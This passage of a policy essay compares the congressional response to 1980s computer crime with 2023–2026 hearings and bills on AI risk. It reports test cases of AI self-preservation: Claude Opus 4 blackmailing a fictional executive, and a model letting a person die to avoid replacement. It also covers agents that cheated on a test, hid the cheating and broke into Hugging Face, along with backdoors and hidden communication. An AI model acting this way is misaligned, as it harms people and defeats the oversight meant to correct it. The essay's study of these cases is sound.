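Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* had "helped inspire" him to do it. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Biden had watched the film at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames*.

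Fortune based this on a more cautious remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), the Associated Press story that quoted Reed, also describes months of work on the order. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. In June, before the film reached American cinemas in July, Biden had told a group of civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed.

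Biden had also seen demonstrations of real software. Reed mentioned fake pictures of Biden and his dog, and voice cloning that needed only three seconds of a person's speech. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling AI-generated material, which became part of the order. They do not link any part of the order to the Entity.

The case that the film influenced Biden's order is weaker than the case that WarGames influenced Reagan's NSDD-145, because work on Biden's order had clearly started before the film came out. At most, the film strengthened a concern Biden already had.

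### *The Matrix* as a wake-up call

On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a scene from *The Matrix*. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he described it as showing the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army" that has escaped human control.

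Krishnamoorthi used the clip partly to explain artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said the army in the film was a form of AGI. But he used the clip mainly as a warning, saying this nightmare scenario should be "a wake-up call for Congress".

Krishnamoorthi also said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would inevitably try to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". This danger differs from the one in *The Matrix*, where the machines obey no government, because an AI that spied on Americans for Beijing would be doing what its owners wanted. *WarGames* had also contained two dangers, of which Washington took up only the intruder. Krishnamoorthi ran his two together but pursued both. He was introducing one bill to keep Chinese AI models out of federal agencies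 and planning another to require that any AGI, American or Chinese, be safe.

The film clip was one of several items in his opening statement. He also showed a woman who could speak again after a stroke with the help of AI, a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who talked about getting rid of his parents, and a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Later, he compared an American model with a Chinese one by displaying their responses to his staff's request for a blog post promoting anorexia. Anthropic's Claude refused and China's DeepSeek complied. This comparison was closer to Blumenthal's cloned voice than to the film because anyone could repeat it, but a single question is weak evidence of how two systems behave in general.

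Members also use fiction to praise AI. In April 2026, the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) covered a meeting with industry panelists at which Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri called a company that had automated its factories the "closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the youngest member of Congress, was hopeful about AI and medicine but had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules, and he imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

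People can also use references to fiction to dismiss a danger. Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons, for example, blamed public opposition on *The Terminator*. Blumenthal clearly expected this kind of dismissal in 2023. But when Republicans questioned the warnings of September 2026, their best-known objections were about exaggeration and motive, and did not mention films.

### Test results as a source of alarm

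At the June 2025 hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test in which the company's researchers made Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, an assistant at a fictional company. They gave the model access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and revealing that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the executive left it running. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly. He added that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and that no one had yet seen such behavior in the real world.

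Krishnamoorthi brought up a second test, in which an AI called Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man named Kyle die. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself and, in effect, kill Kyle. Clark began to explain that the company deliberately put its models into extreme situations. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark agreed.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was more careful to say that the blackmail had happened in an experiment, but he found it disturbing that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. When he asked Clark whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's researchers had shown that a developer could hide such behavior in a model, and that one of the company's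 teams might need a month to find it, to which Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

These tests are stronger evidence than a film but weaker than a real incident. Anthropic's researchers invented the company, the emails and the affair, but they did not write the model's response. The tests therefore show that a model can choose blackmail, but not how likely it is to do so in ordinary use. Neither exchange included a figure for how often it happened even in the test.

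Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked where to build data centers and whether too much attention to safety would make the United States lose its lead over China, and he did not conclude that Congress should slow AI down. Clark compared safety research to airbags and seat belts, which had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defense research center, worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. Ritchie Torres of New York wanted the country to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Clark thought that comparison was partly wrong, because private companies had developed AI from the start.

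The AI policy newsletter Transformer welcomed the hearing in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, which said the members' awareness of the risks would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The members were alarmed, but the same fear led some of them toward safety rules and others toward building faster. Members in 1983 had agreed much more closely on what frightened them and on the basic remedies, which were better passwords and a clearer law.

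### The warnings of September 2026

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 gave Congress an actual break-in to discuss. A House bill soon followed. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The general alarm in Congress came more than six weeks later and had a different cause.

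On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left his job as a researcher at Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He had given up his Anthropic shares to speak out. Two researchers who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction, and Marks thought it could happen within a few years.

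The three were good evidence for Coxon's literal claim that people who build AI believe this. They did not establish that the belief is right, because their posts contained a forecast from informed people at one company, with no new experiment or incident to support it.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days dozens of members called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel on one subject. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" so that AI could flourish.

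One senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who insisted on anonymity, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff the trouble of learning about AI.

Congressional leaders were in less of a hurry. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of a wider one. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but the members went home. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal, who had run the 2023 hearing together,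 pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do if they won a majority.

On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over a security breach, telling the company that the American people deserved to know "the details of what went on", according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he used the recent warnings about extinction to support the investigation. He also called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Senators from both parties sent the company separate sets of questions, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026).

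Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and one of the field's best-known critics; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Sanders wanted them to discuss that incident and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". He invited experts likely to share his concern, and nobody from the major AI companies was due to speak.

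A private briefing may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it leaves the public no testimony to check. This briefing probably did not change Sanders's plans, since he had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill a week after the briefing, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

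### Hawley's hearing on "rogue" agents

Hawley, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, held the public hearing on 30 September under the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined his invitation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

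With Altman absent, the fullest description of the break-in came from Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what he told the senators. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

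LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the number of attacking agents at about 1,000. The difference matters little, but it shows that the witnesses had no single agreed account of the incident. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the larger concern that nobody knew how many such incidents there had been, because many might never become public. Congress had faced the same problem with computer crime in its 1982 and 1983 hearings.

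Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest, and ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger, and he described companies putting AI in charge of designing the next generation of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, said that some models already deceived people knowingly while pursuing other goals. "These are our warning shots," he told the senators. "Next time, we may not be so lucky."

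Gallego asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was only partly in English and not fully intelligible. He suggested that other models might learn to translate it, but called this "a very brittle solution".

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require AI companies to give independent researchers the same access as employees during a model's development. The rule would create work for organizations like his, but it would also address the problem Kim had raised, that outsiders learn only what the companies choose to tell them.

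The senators divided mainly over China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing development might put the country behind. Joni Ernst of Iowa was sure that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego doubted this reasoning and asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy. His doubt is reasonable for agents nobody can control, since Beijing would have its own reasons to fear them. But China could restrain its agents and still develop AI quickly, so the worry about competition remains.

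Paul Ohm, who had once argued that fear of mythical hackers produced bad computer crime laws, testified that the break-in was a "concrete example" of gaps in the law that many people had predicted. His suggestions included letting victims of attacks by AI agents sue under the CFAA.

### Suspicion of the companies

Some Republicans distrusted the alarm because it came from the industry. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had both said AI development should slow, after their companies reported that their models had broken into outside organizations. Troy Downing of Montana, a former mathematics researcher who had founded a software company, saw "a false sense of urgency". He argued that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at their own company, so "there's something else going on there".

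Representative Brad Knott of North Carolina was skeptical of large businesses that wanted "to leverage big government to suppress competition", according to *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026), which draws partly on interviews by Fox News. President Trump went further and called the idea that AI threatened humanity "a HOAX".

Hawley also distrusted the companies, but wanted more regulation as a result. He wasn't sure that AI would ever cause human extinction. He objected that executives admitted their product was out of control and then said, in his words, "But we're not responsible for it". He accused them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, and of wanting to write the regulations themselves. The day before his hearing, Trump and Speaker Johnson had met AI executives at the White House, where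 several signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley instead wanted the companies to be legally liable.

The obvious weakness in Downing's argument is that a company that stops alone loses business to competitors that carry on, so its head can honestly want a rule for everyone and still not stop first. The senators who worried about China made the same argument about countries. Knott's concern is more substantial, because expensive safety rules can keep small companies out of a market even if the people who propose them are sincere. That is a reason to examine how a rule would work, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

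Neither argument fits Coxon well, since he had given up his shares. According to Stan, six outside research groups reported in the week of the warnings that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages. If the companies were exaggerating the danger to get favorable laws, it is odd that outsiders had to uncover some of the evidence.

The industry's position had also reversed since the first computer crime hearings. In 1982 Milton Wessel, the lawyer for the computer service companies, asked Congress to wait for hard data. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for government intervention, while politicians doubted the danger. Not every Republican doubted it. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House AI task force, said recent "warning shots" were very concerning and wanted Congress to act before a "Chernobyl moment" hurt people. He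 thought Trump had been objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight.

### Hugging Face and the 414s

Like the 414s' break-ins, the break-in at Hugging Face gave members a real case to ask witnesses about and exposed a gap in the law. It prompted a bill within days and an investigation within two months, which made it a focusing event in a limited sense.

The order of events was different, however. In 1983 the film came first, and the 414s then seemed to confirm it. In 2026 the real break-in came first, and Congress became widely alarmed only after insiders predicted something far worse. The break-in probably made their prediction easier to believe, but it is hard to tell how much attention the break-in would have received by itself. Patrick and his friends had done most of what Congress then set out to forbid, whereas nothing at Hugging Face came close to the human extinction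 that insiders predicted.

In 1983 the alarm came from screenwriters and teenagers, and the organizations that owned the computers were embarrassed victims. In September 2026 the warnings were increasingly coming from inside the industry, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). The companies were both the main source of information about the danger and the main suspects. They had designed the tests that frightened Dunn, employed the people who warned of extinction and built the agents that broke into other organizations.

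Their representatives nevertheless appeared less often at the events where Congress discussed it:

| Event | Speakers from companies developing AI | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus, a retired professor critical of current AI |
| House hearing, 25 June 2025 | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Thomas Mahnken (defense research), Mark Beall (AI policy group) |
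| Private Senate briefing, 16 September 2026 | None scheduled | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra |
| Senate hearing, 30 September 2026 | None (Altman declined) | Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn, Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette, Daniel Kokotajlo |

Four events are far too few to show whom Congress usually invites, and OpenAI was still meeting members privately. But OpenAI's absence mattered on 30 September, because Hawley's subcommittee had to rely on outside researchers to explain what the company's agents had done. Patrick, who had immunity from prosecution, had been able to tell Glickman's subcommittee exactly how he had gotten in. OpenAI had good reason to be careful about testifying, since a legal advocacy group had sued it the day before over the break-in. Clark's reassurance to Dunn that the companies publish their worrying results holds only if they keep doing so when those results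 can bring lawsuits and investigations.

Patrick could also tell the members that changing the standard passwords would keep him out. Hobbhahn had no equally simple remedy for models that hide what they are doing, but changing passwords could still stop more ordinary attacks. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators about an attacker who had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker toward the network that ran the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

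## Writing law for AI dangers that have not yet happened

People in Congress describe both the attack on Monterrey's water utility and the extinction that Jacob Coxon warned of as AI risks. A person ran the Monterrey attack, and a familiar precaution stopped it. The extinction Coxon warned of has never happened, and nobody knows which precaution would prevent it. Before legislating on either risk, people in Congress need to know how much of it anyone has observed.

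### What has happened and what has not

A danger is speculative if people have forecast it, or produced it only in tests, but it has not yet occurred in the world. Break-ins that AI agents commit without orders stopped being speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gotten into Hugging Face. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a vote on their bill. In the letter, which Solender quotes, they argued that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability "to wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". The incidents show that agents can enter other companies' computers, but "havoc" goes further than the known facts, since the agents at Hugging Face were looking for help with a test.

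It is harder to say whether deception by AI systems is a danger that has already happened. In a test by Anthropic's researchers, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an executive they had invented, and as of June 2025 nobody had seen such behavior in the real world. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills spent days trying to hide that they were cheating. This is better evidence than the blackmail test because nobody had set up the hacking test to provoke deception, but it still came from a test, and the agents were trying to deceive the people running it.

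A developer can also measure what a model can do before anybody misuses it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with "unprecedented cyber capabilities", in April 2026. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. By August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" without specifying its criteria. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) The White House had begun to change its mind three months before OpenAI's disclosure, because of what a model could do rather than any harm it had caused.

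The largest dangers are still forecasts. Nobody has seen a swarm of agents hundreds of times larger than OpenAI's, or AI systems that improve their successors faster than people can check the work. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Like Coxon's post, the statement shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

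A real incident can support a forecast without proving it. On 16 September, ARI and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders about the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. They said it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The incidents make a larger loss of control more believable, because they show that companies do not always control the agents they have, but they cannot show how large the next failure will be. In 1986, the Senate Judiciary Committee similarly went beyond what an incident had shown when it called the break-in at Sloan-Kettering potentially life-threatening.

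### The bills of December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors will have to start again in January 2027, when a new Congress convenes and Democrats take control.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the oldest of the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department so that Congress could regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". According to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity, developers of systems trained with large amounts of computing power could not deploy them without complying with the program,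 and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The U.S. Senate text gives the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. The program would also develop options for Congress to consider, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July 2026. It was the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The draft predated the news about Hugging Face, but the news affected what members wanted from the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*,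 reports that because of the incident, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a cosponsor, wanted to add wording on keeping models contained. The CFAA's clause on medical care came about in much the same way.

The July version put companies into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending would need an independent verification organization, which is a private assessor with a federal license and access to the company's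 unredacted records at any time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then challenge it in federal court. The bill would also have restrained the government by making this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

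Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest in requiring permission, barring the release of any advanced model without approval. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, filling a gap in the CFAA that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

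| | 1984 Act | CFAA (1986) | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone | Anyone | Developers of systems trained with great computing power | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Unauthorized access, plus taking protected information or interfering with a government computer | Unauthorized access, fraud, damage or trade in passwords | Deploying a covered system | Training or deploying a model, or a serious incident | Releasing a model | Internal or outside deployment |
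| Key terms | "Access" and "authorization" undefined | Both still undefined | Coverage depends on computing power | Catastrophe defined by deaths or dollars, "loss of control" undefined | Regulator sets up the evaluations | Government sets the safety standards |
| Evidence | Criminal investigation | Criminal investigation | Energy Department tests | Incident reports, audits, private assessors | Private assessors | Government evaluators, incident reports |
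| Required review | Yearly reports on prosecutions for three years | None | Plan for Congress within 360 days | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every two years | None reported | None announced |
| Protection for outside researchers | None | None | None reported | None in the sponsors' summary | None reported | None announced |

The CFAA of 1986 exempted lawfully authorized police and intelligence work, but not people who test computers for flaws. The AI bills show little sign that Congress has learned from this omission. They rely on assessors whom the developer hires or the government licenses or employs, and the provisions their sponsors have publicized do not help outsiders who find a fault without the company's permission. The July FRONTIER Act also gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, as ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complained,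 even though the alarm of September 2026 started with a former employee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines its terms more carefully than Congress's 1984 computer crime law did. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make a weapon, such as a biological one, by evading control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The last part borrows from criminal law but applies regardless of what the model intended.

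The bill still leaves some of its central terms vague. It doesn't define "loss of control" or "meaningful human oversight". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present long before any harm occurs, so it is unclear how close the harm has to be before the Secretary may act. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor would have to weigh a forecast of benefits against a forecast of disaster, with hardly any past record of either.

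The definition of an incident is more practical. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Anthropic's blackmail test would not count as an incident. The hiding by OpenAI's agents might, because that test was about hacking, not deception. This limit seems sensible, since companies would have less reason to run honest tests if every bad result became an official incident. The June draft left deception out of the definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which the June draft did not, so a billion dollars of damage from thousands of small frauds might have counted under the draft but not under the bill.

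The July bill let officials raise its thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. Officials were supposed to consider that developers keep learning to train models more efficiently, but efficiency is a reason to lower a computing threshold, because an equally dangerous model then takes fewer operations to train. Congress, by contrast, kept widening the CFAA.

Trahan's choice of the Commerce Department also has a precedent. Roll Call quotes her as wanting responsibility for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". After NSDD-145, Congress similarly chose the National Bureau of Standards, part of the same department, over the NSA. The bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.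 In both cases the executive branch acted first, by an order or informally, and Congress then tried to put a civilian agency in charge under published rules. Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing.

SAFE is the only one of these bills that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight" and to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing new models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which presented the outline in November, Jacobs justified it by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Those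 break-ins are a good reason to require incident reports and impose liability, but the limits on growth need a separate argument because they address a danger that has not yet happened.

### A narrow rule for nuclear weapons

Congress has already legislated on one AI danger that has not occurred, the launch of nuclear weapons by a machine. This is the danger in *WarGames* that computer crime law could not address. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Their bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for one, without "meaningful human control". It defined that phrase as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

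The bill did not pass. A weaker provision became law in December 2024, when President Biden signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual law on military programs. Section 1638 of the act makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section does not ban any spending or set a penalty.

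Supporters of this rule didn't need crime statistics. It binds only the government, it repeats a commitment the Defense Department had already made in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and it doesn't depend on a general definition of dangerous AI. The rule was somewhat controversial, since the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had argued in 2019 that the United States should consider an automated system for ordering retaliation, but any mistake in it would do very little harm.

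The narrowness also leaves a gap that the film shows. If the generals had believed WOPR's imaginary Soviet bombers were real and ordered a launch, they would have acted on false information. But people would still have controlled the launch, so the order would not clearly have violated either the 2023 bill or the 2024 policy. A fuller rule would also have to cover warning systems, where automation may help people avoid mistakes, and it would be much harder to write.

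### Waiting for evidence

Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-police". He also feared losing the lead over China. Someone who shares his view could cite the CFAA. Paul Ohm argued that fear of brilliant hackers led to a law that prosecutors used against ordinary people. If Congress writes an AI law amid the fears of September 2026, the law may be equally loose and may harm researchers or small companies years later.

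The dates do not fit this reading very well. The 1984 Act, which Congress passed while the alarm was fresh, was narrow. Congress added the broad provisions between 1994 and 2008, when it had real intrusions to study, so more evidence about the danger did not lead to more careful wording.

Waiting also did not produce much evidence. The reliable figures that Don Edwards lacked in 1982 were still missing two years later. Victims had no duty to report anything, so waiting another year would probably have produced only more guesses. Andy Kim raised the same problem about AI agents at Hawley's hearing in September 2026. Anyone who wants Congress to wait should be able to say who will collect the evidence in the meantime.

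### Acting early

Advocates of early action can point to Willis Ware and Donn Parker, whose warnings Washington was slow to act on. Ware, Parker and the writers of *WarGames* were right about how outsiders could get into computer systems, and owners who had listened to the experts could have kept the 414s out.

People can correctly predict a danger without knowing how to write a law against it. Ware and Parker could describe an intrusion long before anybody could draft a statute that covered it. Bill Nelson's bill might not have applied to Neal Patrick in 1983 even if Congress had passed it in 1982. An early AI law could have the same problem. For example, a program that tests one model at a time might not detect what hundreds of agents do together. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill before anyone knew that this could happen.

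People retell Ware's warning because it came true, but one good prediction chosen afterward is little help in judging how far to trust experts who are alarmed today. Parker's institute also produced estimates of losses that nobody could confirm. The film's warning about automated launch has not come true in more than forty years, perhaps because people kept control of the missiles and perhaps because the danger was smaller than it looked.

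Even so, this objection counts more against a detailed law than against an early one. Nothing in the history of the CFAA suggests that Congress would have done harm in 1978 by requiring owners of important computers to change default passwords or report intrusions.

### Gathering evidence first

Reporting and testing would let Congress act before it decides which forecasts are right. Glickman's subcommittee recommended a version of this in 1984, when it asked for a national commission and uniform reporting of computer crime. Today's closest equivalent is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which CAISI would track how far AI systems carry out research and develop new models by themselves. The announced provisions do not limit such work. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill takes a similar approach but is stricter, since a company that refused testing could not deploy its system.

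California reached a similar position on its second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their models, submit to audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. The following year he signed SB 53, which focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York and Illinois have since passed related laws.

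Two groups of researchers argued in 2025 about how much evidence a regulator should need. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose and harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence. They noted that the tobacco and oil industries had called for more evidence to delay regulation. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, were more hopeful that policy could follow the science, and wanted governments to decide in advance how evidence should shape their rules.

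The two papers agree on most of the practical steps. Both want governments to require or encourage evaluations, more disclosure and better tracking of harm after release. They differ mainly on the burden of proof while the evidence is still missing. Casper and his co-authors argue that thin evidence about a risk is itself a reason to make companies disclose more, because the companies hold the information. The history of computer crime supports their argument, since the FBI's low count in 1982 partly reflected how it kept its records.

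A testing program depends on its testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a blueprint that would require models to pass a federal assessment, arguing that the requirement would work only as well as CAISI could keep up with every new frontier model. The institute also doubted that Congress should rely on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. With only about five leading companies to check, government staff might be faster and more independent. SAFE roughly follows that advice, while FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private organizations. The July FRONTIER Act does include some protection against conflicts of interest. An assessor could lose its license if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the assessors were.

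The other objection is delay. The Energy Department's plan would arrive almost a year after enactment, and Congress would then have to pass a second law. Most of SAFE's provisions would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. This is quick compared with the seven years between Ribicoff's first bill and the 1984 Act. But home computers did much the same things in 1984 as in 1983, while the leading AI models of 2026 may be out of date before the regulator has hired its staff.

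Of the three readings, this one holds up best against the objections to it. A duty to report incidents is useful whether the forecasts are right or wrong, and it would have provided an answer to the question that Edwards, Glickman and Kim all asked without success. But reporting alone is not enough for a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

### Developers instead of intruders

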